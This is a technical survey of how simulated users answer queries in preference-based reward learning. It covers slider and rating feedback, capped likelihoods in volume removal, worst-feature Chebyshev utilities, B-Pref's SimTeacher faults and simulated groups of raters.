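A choice between two trajectories does not record how much better the winner is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let the user answer with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. Zero means no preference. Their simulated user sets the slider in four steps:

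1. Find L, the largest reward gap between any two available trajectories.
2. Divide the gap in the current query by αL. If the result is beyond 1 or −1, move it back to that end of the slider. The saturation, α, is the fraction of the largest gap at which the user pushes the slider all the way.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
4. Round to the nearest step of size ε, staying within the slider's ends.

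Before noise and rounding, the example gives these positions, with positive values favouring the first trajectory:

| Query | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.6 / 1.3 = 0.46 | 0.6 / 0.65 = 0.92 |
| B or C | 0.7 / 1.3 = 0.54 | 1 |
| A or C | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.1, the two answers for A and B become 0.5 and 0.9. Two users with identical rewards can give very different answers, so the learner has to estimate α along with the weights.

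The slider can provide information that a choice cannot. In the earlier four-candidate example, choosing between A and B could not separate (0.6, −0.8) from (0.6, 0.8), since both put A ahead by 0.6. But under (0.6, 0.8), 0.6 is also the largest gap among the three trajectories, so the user would push the slider to the end whatever the value of α. If the noise is small, an answer of 0.46 practically rules out (0.6, 0.8). Wilde and colleagues proved that, without noise, the worst-case error after slider answers is never larger than after plain choices on the same queries.

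This extra information depends on the user knowing L, the largest gap in the whole pool. The simulated user knows L before answering the first question. A real person who has seen only A and B cannot know how much worse the other trajectories are, and may use the slider differently after seeing some of them.

The saturation also affects reliability, because the noise is in slider units, not reward units. At σ = 0.1, the noise in the example is equivalent to 0.13 units of reward if α = 1, but only 0.03 if α = 0.25. If the rewards in a large pool are spread evenly from worst to best, a user with α = 1 would lean towards the wrong trajectory in about 7% of random pairs, and a user with α = 0.25 in about 2%. Users who exaggerate small differences are therefore more accurate in this simulation, which might not be true of people.

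### What the slider simulation compared

Wilde and colleagues tested the slider in a driving simulator with ten features and a pool of 200 trajectories. They drew 71 weight vectors and gave each one four values of α (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), for 284 simulated users per method, all with σ = 0.1. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, after 20 queries:

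| How the program chose queries | Three answers | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The appendix lists somewhat different final values, such as 0.79 and 0.90 for information gain, but the slider still does better. In the main results, the behaviour best under the learned weights already earned 97% of the best possible reward with three answers and either active method, and the slider raised this to 100%.

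The three-answer baseline was the same simulated user with a very coarse slider. Setting ε = 1 leaves only the positions −1, 0 and 1, where 0 means "About Equal". Positions between −0.5 and 0.5 round to 0, so at α = 1 and without noise, the user calls two trajectories equal unless their gap is at least half the largest gap in the pool. A and B have a gap of 0.6, which gives a position of 0.46 and rounds to a tie. B and C have a gap of 0.7, which gives 0.54, so the user prefers B. With σ = 0.1, the user calls the first pair equal 65% of the time and the second 35% of the time, although their gaps differ by only 0.1.

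Ties would be very common under this rule. In a pool with evenly spread rewards, a user without noise would call 75% of random pairs equal at α = 1 and 23% at α = 0.25. The average over the four values of α is about half of all pairs. A person with an "About Equal" button could easily call fewer pairs equal.

A tie is still informative, because the learner can use the rounding rule to infer that the gap is below half of αL. The researchers report slightly poorer results with a user who had to name a winner every time than with the three-answer user. They also acknowledge in the appendix that their rounding affects when users answer "About Equal". In their defence, they note that the baseline reached a higher alignment than an earlier study had found for three answers with information gain in a simpler, four-feature version of the simulator. But they had also replaced that study's logistic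 noise with Gaussian noise, so the higher alignment could come from cleaner answers.

The gain of about 0.1 in alignment is therefore the benefit of a fine slider over a very coarse one when the user moves both in proportion to reward and the learner knows this rule. A fuller test would add three-answer users with narrower bands for ties. It would also vary the noise, since σ = 0.1 is optimistic. Pilot trials with people led the researchers to use σ = 0.35 in their user studies. In further simulations at σ = 0.3, every method did worse, but the slider still did best.

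### Ratings of single options

A slider answer still depends on a comparison, whereas a rating of a single trajectory depends on the level of its reward, so adding a constant to every reward would change the ratings. A simulator of such ratings therefore has to specify the user's scale as well as the reward, usually by dividing the range of possible rewards into bins.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings from 1 to 10 for short segments of behaviour. They computed the total reward of each segment in a calibration set, giving later steps less weight, and divided the range of these totals into ten bins of equal width. Apart from rounding, this makes the rating linear in the reward. In the cup example, the range from −0.5 to 0.8 gives bins 0.13 wide, so C gets a 1, B a 6 and A a 10.

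Equal-width bins are sensitive to extreme rewards. If the calibration set also included a trajectory with a reward of −4.2, each bin would be 0.5 wide, and C, B and A would get ratings of 8, 9 and 10. These ratings would be much closer together, even though the user's opinion of the three trajectories would be the same.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by placing the boundaries at percentiles. With five ratings, each bin contains a fifth of the segments, so one extreme segment hardly moves the boundaries, but a one-point difference no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of reward. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the middle bin is only about 0.5 wide, while the lowest covers everything more than 0.84 below the average.

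Their simulated user also makes errors, according to a rule called the ordered logit. If F(x) is the logistic rule's probability for a gap of x at β = 1, and the boundaries are ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on, a trajectory with reward R gets rating k with probability

P(k) = F(ψ_k − R) − F(ψ_(k−1) − R),

where the first boundary is minus infinity and the last is plus infinity. This describes someone who sees the reward with logistic noise and reports the bin in which it appears to fall. With three ratings and boundaries at −0.15 and 0.5, halfway between the rewards in the example, the probabilities are:

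| Trajectory | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.8) | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| B (0.2) | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| C (−0.5) | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

B belongs in the middle bin but lands there only 16% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the bin.

Metz and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the rating itself, keeping the result on the scale from 1 to 10. They call the noise level β, so in their paper a higher β means a less reliable user. (As printed, their formula limits the noise, instead of the noisy rating, to between 1 and 10, which would only raise ratings.) In two simulated walking tasks, noise reduced the accuracy of learned rewards more when they were learned from ratings and comparisons than from descriptions, which score groups of similar states and actions. However, the ratings and comparisons were not equally difficult, because the simulator skipped comparisons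 between segments with nearly equal rewards but rated segments however close their rewards were. The researchers describe the Gaussian noise as a simple assumption and recommend fitting it to measurements of people.

Learners also differ in how much they infer from a rating. Metz and colleagues' learner treats it as a quantity to predict, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 9 to 10. This suits their equal-width simulator but could mislead the learner if a person used the scale unevenly. The learner in *MAVRL* assumes an ordered logit, whose boundaries can be unevenly spaced. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the ratings. Its learner takes one trajectory from each rating class and adjusts the reward until it ranks them in the same order.

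To test the effect of a wrong noise model, Baur and colleagues added Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the rewards behind the ratings, but did not account for these errors in the learner. In two small grid worlds, a learner with only ratings kept 72% and 51% of its earlier performance, while one that also had comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops kept at least 90%. All the feedback was simulated, and the learner did not choose its own questions.

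### The assumption of a stable scale

A simulated user with fixed bins applies the same scale from the first rating to the last, but a real person's scale can shift. Someone who has watched a robot fail twenty times may give a mediocre attempt a 7, then give a better one a 5 an hour later because the robot has improved and their expectations have risen. A learner that assumes a fixed scale would rank the first attempt higher. Comparisons avoid this problem because the user judges both options at the same time.

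Kharyal and colleagues showed that their method can tolerate random errors in ratings as long as better trajectories still get higher ratings on average. A drifting scale can break that condition. In some of their simulations, the scale changes during training. The simulated user first sorts poor trajectories into several classes, merges those classes into one low class as the robot improves, and adds a class when a trajectory falls outside the current range. These changes follow a schedule without error, so they represent a person who revises the scale in an orderly way.

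The same researchers asked eight people to rate clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. Participants chose how many rating classes to use and could extend the scale if they saw something worse than their lowest rating. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes contained a single clip, whereas the simulated datasets had the same number of clips in each class. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards, which a simulated user without noise would do only near a class boundary.

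Despite these differences, robots trained on the human ratings of the reaching task did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ones. The participants had written guidance on which behaviours were better, which probably made their ratings more alike than they would have been without it. They could have rated similar clips differently because their scale shifted, because they were careless, or because they responded to qualities that the task's reward function leaves out. Showing each person some clips twice, early and late in the session, would help distinguish these causes, since a quality missing from the reward function would affect both ratings of the same clip.

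## Min-type users: likelihoods capped at one and judgement by the worst feature

Several robot-learning programs interpret answers with a formula even simpler than the logistic curve. If d is the reward gap of the option the user picked over the one they rejected, the answer gets the value

f(d) = min(1, exp(d)).

A candidate weight vector that agrees with the user's choice scores 1, however large the reward gap between the options. If it disagrees, its score falls exponentially with the size of that gap.

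In multi-objective optimization, a "min" user is usually a person who judges each option by its worst feature. That rule defines the reward, whereas the capped formula describes how answers depend on the reward.

### How the cap entered reward learning

The cap comes from the work on volume removal by Sadigh and colleagues. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in a chapter with the same title as their paper. The chapter models people's answers with the logistic rule at β = 1. The program samples weight vectors from its belief with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits more probable vectors more often.

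The walk should start near the mode, the most probable vector, but finding the mode of a belief built from logistic curves takes a separate optimization. Sadigh avoided this by using the cap in the belief update. The zero vector gives every option the same reward, so it never disagrees with an answer and always scores the maximum of 1. Every walk can therefore start from zero. (The printed algorithm puts the sign that records the answer outside the exponential, which would produce negative values whenever the user picks the second option. The derivation has it in the right place.)

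Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, adopted the cap for the same reason, and Biyik and colleagues kept it in their 2024 work on batches. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, present the capped formula as an approximation to the logistic rule, though it omits the β in their logistic formula.

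Sadigh, and later Bıyık and colleagues, used the cap only in the learner's likelihood and generated the answers with an oracle. Bıyık and Sadigh did the same in every task except an abstract linear system, where the simulated user was logistic.

Sadigh's test used a driving simulator. Each query showed two five-step trajectories for a car in the same traffic, and the hidden reward had five features: distance to the road's edges, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and closeness to another car. The program constructed each query from scratch, and after 200 answers its probability distribution over the reward weights was centred close to the true values. It learned faster than a version that searched a fixed sample of queries, and much faster than one that did not try to choose informative queries.

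Sadigh also ran a small study in which each person answered ten questions. Participants tended to prefer driving based on their learned weights over driving based on altered ones. But most of them had very similar learned weights, which Sadigh attributed to limitations of the features and the simulator. The study therefore does not show that the method can detect differences between people.

### What the cap gives the sampler

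The logarithm of the capped likelihood is min(0, d). With a uniform prior, the log-probability of a weight vector is therefore the negative of the total reward the user gave up according to that vector, up to a constant. In the earlier example, the user picked A over B and then B over C. Under the candidate weights (−0.6, 0.8), the user gave up 0.6 in the first choice and 0.7 in the second, so the candidate's score is −1.3. Under the true weights, the user gave up nothing, so the score is 0.

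The function min(0, d) is concave in the weights, with a flat top and a downward slope on one side. Sums of concave functions are concave, so the belief is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. It therefore has no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck, and efficient methods exist for sampling from it.

Sadigh notes that the capped and logistic functions are both log-concave, so log-concavity alone is not a reason to prefer the cap. For the logistic probability P, the second derivative of log P is −P(1 − P), which is never positive. The cap's advantages are that its mode can be found without a search and its arithmetic is slightly simpler.

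Some learners also work without log-concavity. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues modelled drivers who switch between moods, each with its own reward weights. The probability of an answer is then a sum over possible moods, which need not be log-concave even if every term is. They used uncapped logistic terms and a more general sampler.

Because the likelihood is capped at one, it cannot distinguish the zero vector, which represents a user who answers at random, from a vector that fits every answer. Suppose the user has picked the better option in ten queries, each with a true reward gap of 1. Under the logistic rule, the likelihood of these answers is about 45 times higher for the true weights than for the zero vector. Under the capped rule, the two likelihoods are equal.

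The usual starting belief limits this problem. It is uniform over all weight vectors of length one or less, so with five features it assigns only about 3% probability to vectors shorter than half the maximum length.

### Why the capped values are not probabilities

The probabilities of a user's two possible answers should add up to one. The capped values add up to 1 + exp(−|d|), where |d| is the size of the gap:

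| Query | Better option | Worse option | Sum | Better option's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.549 | 1.549 | 0.646 |
| B or C | 1 | 0.497 | 1.497 | 0.668 |
| A or C | 1 | 0.273 | 1.273 | 0.786 |
| Two identical options | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.500 |

The last column contains the logistic probabilities at β = 1. The result is the same for any gap d, because the better option's share is 1 / (1 + exp(−|d|)), which is the logistic formula. A designer who simulates a "capped" user and rescales the two likelihoods to sum to one will therefore get an ordinary logistic user.

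A learner can use the raw values in Bayes' rule because it rescales its belief afterwards. But the missing divisor depends on the gap, which differs between weight vectors, so it does not cancel out. Compared with the logistic rule, the cap shifts the odds after each answer by up to a factor of two towards a vector that gives the options equal scores and away from one that gives them very different scores. In the four-candidate example, the two answers raise the probability of the true weights to 0.37 under the cap and 0.41 under the logistic rule.

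Using the raw values to generate answers would be a more serious mistake. Suppose the simulated user picks the first option with probability min(1, exp(d)), where d is now the gap of the first option over the second, and otherwise picks the second. The user always picks A when A comes first, but picks B 55% of the time when B comes first. Given two identical options, the user always picks the first.

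Shuffling the order would hide this bias from anyone who looked only at average accuracy. The user would pick A over B 73% of the time, which would seem plausible for a fairly reliable person. But if a learner always showed its top-ranked option first, the answers would tend to confirm its existing ranking.

### Volume removal and identical options

The cap also changes which questions a program prefers. In volume removal, "volume" is the total of the belief before rescaling. An answer multiplies each weight vector's probability by f, so it removes, on average over the belief,

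volume removed = E[1 − f(answer)].

The answer is unknown when the query is chosen, so Sadigh's method scores each query by the smaller of the two possible volumes and picks the query with the highest score. Bıyık and Sadigh, and Palan and colleagues, use the same worst-case rule. Other versions weight the two volumes by the probabilities of the answers.

With the logistic rule, both versions favour the same queries. If p is the program's probability that the user will pick the first option, picking the first removes a volume of 1 − p and picking the second removes p. The smaller of these volumes and their weighted average, 2p(1 − p), are both largest at p = 1/2.

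This explains the failure that Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions*. Two identical options have p = 1/2 under every weight vector, so no query can score higher. A query has the same score if half of the belief's probability is on weight vectors that make one answer certain and half is on weight vectors that make the other certain, but it would be far more informative.

Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the user. Under one, the first option is better by some gap, and under the other, it is worse by the same gap. The scores are:

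| Gap under the two hypotheses | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, capped | Information gain, logistic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (identical options) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| +2 and −2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| +4 and −4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

For gaps of +2 and −2, the capped values of the first answer are 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Their average is 0.568, so the volume removed is 0.432. For identical options, both values are 1 and nothing is removed. With the cap, volume removal ranks these five queries in the same order as information gain, with the useless query of identical options last.

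The papers that describe the failure do not seem to mention this exception. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues requires the probabilities of the answers to add up to one, so it does not apply to the capped function. It is also unclear how much the exception mattered in practice, because Sadigh uses the same symbol for the logistic and capped functions, and the search for queries could have used either.

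The distinction is relevant to a disagreement about why volume removal sometimes produces poor queries. The search for a query is non-convex, so it can stop at an option that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Palan and colleagues blamed this for uninformative queries and responded by adding the user's own demonstration, or the trajectory picked last time, as an extra option. Bıyık and colleagues argued that non-convexity makes the method work, because it stops the search from reaching the useless optimum. Their argument is right for the logistic score. With a capped score, identical options are the worst query, so Palan and colleagues' explanation is more plausible.

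Even with the cap, a query can score zero when its answer would be informative. Suppose the first option is ahead by 2 under one hypothesis and the options are tied under the other. Picking the first option is consistent with both hypotheses, so it removes nothing and the query scores zero. But the logistic user would pick the first option 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, so the answer would provide about 0.13 bits of information.

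Sadigh proved a guarantee for the logistic version of volume removal. If the program picks the best query at each step and asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that strategy would remove. Guaranteeing 95% therefore requires three times as many questions. Bıyık and Sadigh extended the guarantee to batches by assuming pessimistically that only one query in each batch removes any volume, so guaranteeing 95% with batches of ten would require 30 times as many. Both proofs ignore errors from sampling and from the search for queries.

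However, an algorithm can remove volume without learning anything. Under the logistic rule, each pair of identical options halves the volume, so 20 such questions would remove more than 99.9999% of it but leave the belief unchanged after rescaling.

Programs can also divide the belief without either curve. *Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) describes a method that looks for queries splitting the belief as evenly as possible. After each answer, the method raises the probability of every hypothesis that fits and lowers the rest, with an adjustable strength to allow for mistakes. This update is close to the nine-in-ten assumption in the earlier example.

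### Users who judge by the worst feature

With a weighted sum, a high enough score on one feature can make up for any low score on another. A robot could pass dangerously close to a child and still earn a high reward by moving fast enough. A user who judges by the worst feature would rate this behavior poorly however fast the robot moved.

Suppose the user scores three new trajectories from 0 to 10 on speed and on clearance, the distance kept from obstacles, and cares equally about both:

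| Trajectory | Speed | Clearance | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| G | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

A user who averages the scores prefers E to F. A worst-feature user prefers F, and making E even faster would not change that.

The usual formula for such a user is the Chebyshev utility,

U = −max over features of λ_i |y_i − z_i|,

where y_i is the option's score on feature i, z_i is the ideal score and λ_i is the importance of the feature. The user finds the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal and wants it to be as small as possible. If the ideal is 10 on both features and both λ are 1, then U is −7 for E and −5 for F and G. The ideal has to be at least as good as any available option, since the formula would otherwise count exceeding it as a fault.

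F and G tie even though G is just as fast and keeps further from obstacles. The augmented Chebyshev utility breaks such ties by also subtracting a small multiple, γ, of the sum of all the shortfalls. With γ = 0.05, the utilities of E, F and G are −7.4, −5.5 and −5.3.

Researchers in multi-objective optimization use this formula because weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal options, which are those that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Suppose three options have scores of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). All three are Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum with positive weights ranks the balanced one first. When the weights add up to one, the balanced option scores 4 and at least one of the extremes scores 5 or more. A worst-feature user with equal weights picks the balanced option, so a simulator that uses only weighted sums cannot represent that user.

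*An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025), which is about trading accuracy for privacy in data analysis, describes the Chebyshev formula as widely used to model a decision-maker's utility. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) also assumes a Chebyshev-type utility and learns it from pairwise comparisons and "improvement requests", in which the person names an objective they want improved. Such requests suit a worst-feature user, whose utility rises only when the worst objective improves.

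A fully specified simulated user of this kind appears in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025). To answer a comparison, the user:

1. converts each option's results into scores that reflect the user's soft and hard bounds, the levels they would like and the levels they insist on;
2. combines the scores with the augmented Chebyshev formula and hidden importance weights;
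3. adds random noise to each option's utility;
4. picks the option with the higher noisy utility.

The noise enters as in Thurstone's model, and "min" describes only how the user combines the scores. The paper's proposed method has a different kind of simulated user, who adjusts the bounds instead of comparing pairs. In one version, the program also shows a sensitivity analysis, and the simulated user makes larger adjustments on the assumption that the analysis would make a person more confident. Any benefit of the analysis in simulation therefore depends partly on that assumption.

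*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) calls linear utility, a weighted sum of features, "quite prevalent" in the field and uses it for most of its simulated agents, drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. People making moral judgements might well refuse to let a strength offset a serious fault, so worst-feature agents would be a useful addition to such tests.

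A learner that assumes a weighted sum can be badly wrong about a worst-feature user. Suppose E and F each gain 4 points of clearance, giving them scores of (9, 7) and (5, 9). The difference between them is still (4, −2), so a linear learner predicts the same preference as before. But the worst scores are now 7 and 5, so the user switches from F to E. The learner treats both comparisons as the same question and can explain the opposite answers only as noise or near-indifference, even though the user may have made no mistake.

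Giving the learner the Chebyshev formula would fix this, but it would give up the guarantee of log-concave beliefs that led Sadigh to use the cap. With a weighted sum, the reward gap is linear in the unknown weights, so both the logistic and capped rules produce log-concave beliefs. The gap between two Chebyshev utilities is not linear in the importance weights. With three or more features, the weights that fit a single answer can form a non-convex region, so the belief may have several peaks, and a random walk that starts at one of them may miss the others.

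## Adding ties, skipped questions, slips and short memory

Someone comparing two clips of a robot may refuse to choose because both are bad, call them equal, press the wrong button, or remember only how each clip ended. Lee and colleagues built these behaviours into SimTeacher, the program that generates the answers in *B-Pref*. Researchers were still using and adapting *B-Pref*'s simulated users in 2026.

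### How SimTeacher answers a question

A query shows two segments of equal length. Each step of a segment has a true reward, and the segment's hidden reward is their sum. SimTeacher then goes through four steps:

1. If both segments have rewards below a threshold, δ_skip, it discards the query and gives no answer.
2. If the two rewards differ by less than another threshold, δ_equal, it declares a tie, which the learner treats as half a vote for each segment.
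3. Otherwise, it adds up the rewards again with more weight on recent steps. For a segment with rewards r_1 to r_H, the weighted total is W = r_H + γr_(H−1) + γ²r_(H−2) + … + γ^(H−1)r_1. It picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(W_A − W_B))).
4. With probability ε (epsilon), it flips the answer.

The number γ (gamma) is at most 1. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, and lower values represent a shorter memory.

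Suppose a teacher with δ_skip = 0.3, δ_equal = 0.65, β = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1 compares pairs of the cup-carrying robot's three trajectories, A, B and C, whose rewards are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5. The teacher skips the pair B and C because neither reward reaches 0.3, and calls A and B equal because their rewards differ by 0.6, which is less than 0.65. It states a preference only between A and C. The logistic rule gives A a probability of 0.786, and the slips in step 4 reduce this to 0.9 × 0.786 + 0.1 × 0.214 = 0.729.

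Whether the teacher skips a question depends on how high the rewards are, as well as on the gap between them. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the gaps unchanged, but this teacher would no longer skip B or C. Even with δ_skip set to zero, the teacher would still skip any pair in which both rewards are negative, so a designer who wants it to answer every question in a task with penalties should remove step 1.

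The tie rule uses a hard threshold, so this teacher always reports a tie at a gap of 0.64 and never at 0.66. In the model by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, the "About Equal" answer becomes gradually less likely as the gap grows.

### The six standard teachers

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | δ_skip | δ_equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
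| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | adaptive | 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | adaptive |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's appendix lists Mistake with ε = 0, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text has 0.1.)

The tasks in *B-Pref* have rewards on different scales, so Lee and colleagues tied the thresholds for Skip and Equal to the robot's current performance. The threshold is a tenth of the robot's average reward over the length of one segment. If an episode has 1,000 steps and a segment has 50, the threshold is 0.5 for a robot that averages a total reward of 100 per episode, and 4 for one that averages 800. The Equal teacher would therefore prefer one of two segments whose total rewards differ by 2 early in training, but call the same segments equal later on. Because the threshold depends on performance, two learning methods also get different teachers once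 one performs better than the other.

Stoc has no such adjustment and keeps β at 1 on every task and throughout training. When the reward gap between two segments is 4, it picks the better one 98% of the time, but when the gap is 0.5, only 62%. An untrained robot earns little reward in any segment, so most gaps are small at first, and Stoc's answers are least reliable early in training.

### Slips and close calls

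Stoc and Mistake teachers both give wrong answers, but they tend to err on different queries. If the logistic rule picks the better option with probability P, adding slips with probability ε changes this to ε + (1 − 2ε)P. The table compares a Mistake teacher with a logistic teacher at β = 2.8, whose average error rate over the three cup queries is about the same. The table also includes a very close pair and a very easy one.

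| Query | Reward gap | Errors, Mistake (ε = 0.1) | Errors, logistic (β = 2.8) | Errors, both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close pair | 0.05 | 10% | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| A or B | 0.6 | 10% | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| B or C | 0.7 | 10% | 12.3% | 19.9% |
| A or C | 1.3 | 10% | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| Very easy pair | 3.0 | 10% | 0.02% | 10.0% |

The Mistake teacher is implausible at the top of the table, where it gets nine out of ten answers right about a difference that a person could hardly see. At the bottom, its mistakes harm the learner more than the logistic teacher's do. If the learner assumes logistic noise with β = 2.8, a wrong answer about the very easy pair has a probability of about one in 4,400 under the true reward, so the learner will distort its reward function considerably to make that answer more likely. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), which tests a robot-learning method with flip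 rates of 0.1 and 0.15, describes such flips as labels "that no reward function can explain".

Including the slip rate in the learner's likelihood can limit the effect of wrong answers. With ε = 0.1, the probability of any answer stays between 0.1 and 0.9, so a single answer can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by a factor of 9 at most. Label smoothing, a common method in which the learner treats each answer as only 95% certain, gives weaker protection because the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong answer still grows with the reward gap. Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing with the Mistake teacher and found only marginal gains.

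### Judging by the end of the clip

At γ = 0.9, the last step of a segment has a weight of 1, and the step ten places earlier has a weight of 0.35. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps have about two-thirds of the total weight and the first step has almost none.

This can reverse a preference. Suppose segment J starts well and then becomes mediocre, while segment K is mediocre until a strong finish:

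| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | | |
| J | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 4.33 |
| K | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.51 |

J has the higher hidden reward, but the Myopic teacher picks K. Because its β is infinite, it will pick K every time the program repeats the question, so a majority vote would not help.

The teacher's neglect of early steps may still do little harm over a whole training run. If the program cuts segments at random points, a good moment is as likely to fall at the end of a segment as at the beginning. The neglect then affects all kinds of behaviour about equally, and the learner can still identify the good moments.

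### What the 2021 benchmark found

Lee and colleagues tested the six teachers on four simulated tasks: making a two-legged robot walk, making a four-legged robot (Quadruped) walk, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping an object into a hole with a robot arm. They ran each combination ten times with two learning algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. Both train a neural reward model from comparisons while the robot learns to act. PEBBLE reuses the robot's old experience more efficiently and did better on most of the tasks.

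Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, the three teachers that never give a wrong answer. Mistake and Stoc often led to poor results, although the Mistake teacher gave a wrong answer only one time in ten.

On Quadruped, Skip and Equal were more useful than Oracle. Equal probably helped because a tie pulls the predicted rewards of two nearly equal segments together. Oracle gives the same answer whether one segment is slightly or vastly better, so the learner pushes their predicted rewards apart even when the segments are nearly equal. Skip may help by removing comparisons between two failures, from which the learner can learn little about how to succeed. These explanations are guesses, as the experiments did not test them.

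### One fault at a time, or all at once

Because each standard teacher has a single fault, researchers can trace any drop in performance compared with Oracle to that fault.

But testing faults separately misses how they interact. For example, ties can hide logistic noise. The logistic user with β = 5 got about 8% of random pairs wrong in the earlier example, where rewards had a standard deviation of one. With a tie threshold of 0.5, the same user calls 28% of the pairs equal, and only about 1% of the remaining answers are wrong.

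Short memory has the opposite effect. If one 50-step segment is better by 0.05 at every step, the gap is 2.5, and a teacher with β = 1 picks the better segment 92% of the time. At γ = 0.9, the weights add up to about 10 instead of 50, so the gap shrinks to 0.5 and the teacher picks the better segment only 62% of the time. The Myopic teacher doesn't show this effect because its β is infinite.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, applied all the faults to every query. They used γ = 0.9, β = 12 and a slip rate of 0.1, and set both the skip and tie thresholds at a tenth of the user's average segment reward over a fixed pool. SimTeacher uses the plain totals to decide on skips and ties, and applies the short memory only when choosing between clips. Kim and Choi applied the short memory first, so that it affects all three decisions, which is more consistent.

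Their simulated users each wanted a walking robot to move at a particular speed, and in some tests also to use a certain amount of energy or keep its body at a certain height. Compared with oracle answers, the faults lowered average satisfaction under their method in four of eight settings and raised it in the other four. This does not mean the faults are harmless, because Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with an oracle on at least 90% of held-out pairs, so most of the errors had averaged out before the robot began to learn. Their test covered training robots on good reward models, so it provides little evidence about learning a reward from a few faulty answers.

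*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the faults for users who label single segments as good or bad. For each label, they drew one of the five faults at random. They reported that this altered 16% of the labels at one setting and 28% at another. Their method sorts 30 simulated users into a few groups and trains one robot policy per group. It largely kept its lead over the alternatives at both settings.

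### Simulated groups of raters

Large projects often collect answers from many people, and researchers have simulated this in several ways. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, generated 100 raters for each task by drawing SimTeacher's settings at random:

- β was 1, 5 or infinite.
- γ was between 0.8 and 1.
- The slip rate was between 0 and 0.2.
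- The tie threshold was between 0 and 0.2.

Despite the title, all 100 raters have the same preferences and differ only in how they err. Each query goes to a random rater, and the learner does not use the rater's identity, so the probability of each answer is the average over the 100 raters. A single simulated user with those average probabilities would produce statistically identical data.

With these raters, PEBBLE earned about half as much as it did with an oracle on the two-legged walking task. Xue and colleagues nearly closed the gap by limiting how much the reward model's internal representations could vary. They also compared 1, 10 and 100 raters on a running task, and their method's advantage over PEBBLE grew with the number of raters. They attributed this to the diversity of the answers. But a crowd of this kind is equivalent to one average user, so the result could also depend on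 which raters they drew. A single random rater might have a slip rate of 1% or 19%.

Knowing which rater gave each answer is useful when some raters are much better than others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups of reliable, random and adversarial raters. Its learner estimates a trust value for each rater, which replaces β in the logistic rule and can be negative. If the learner correctly reverses the answers of a rater who is wrong nine times out of ten, that rater is as informative as one who is right nine times out of ten.

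Reversing the reward and every trust value gives exactly the same probabilities, so nobody can tell from the data alone who is reliable. The method therefore needs a reliable majority. When it had one, it found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic settings. It also outperformed PEBBLE and two methods designed for noisy answers on four robot-control tasks. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicting answers without tracking who gave them, by training several reward models and blending them differently for each trajectory.

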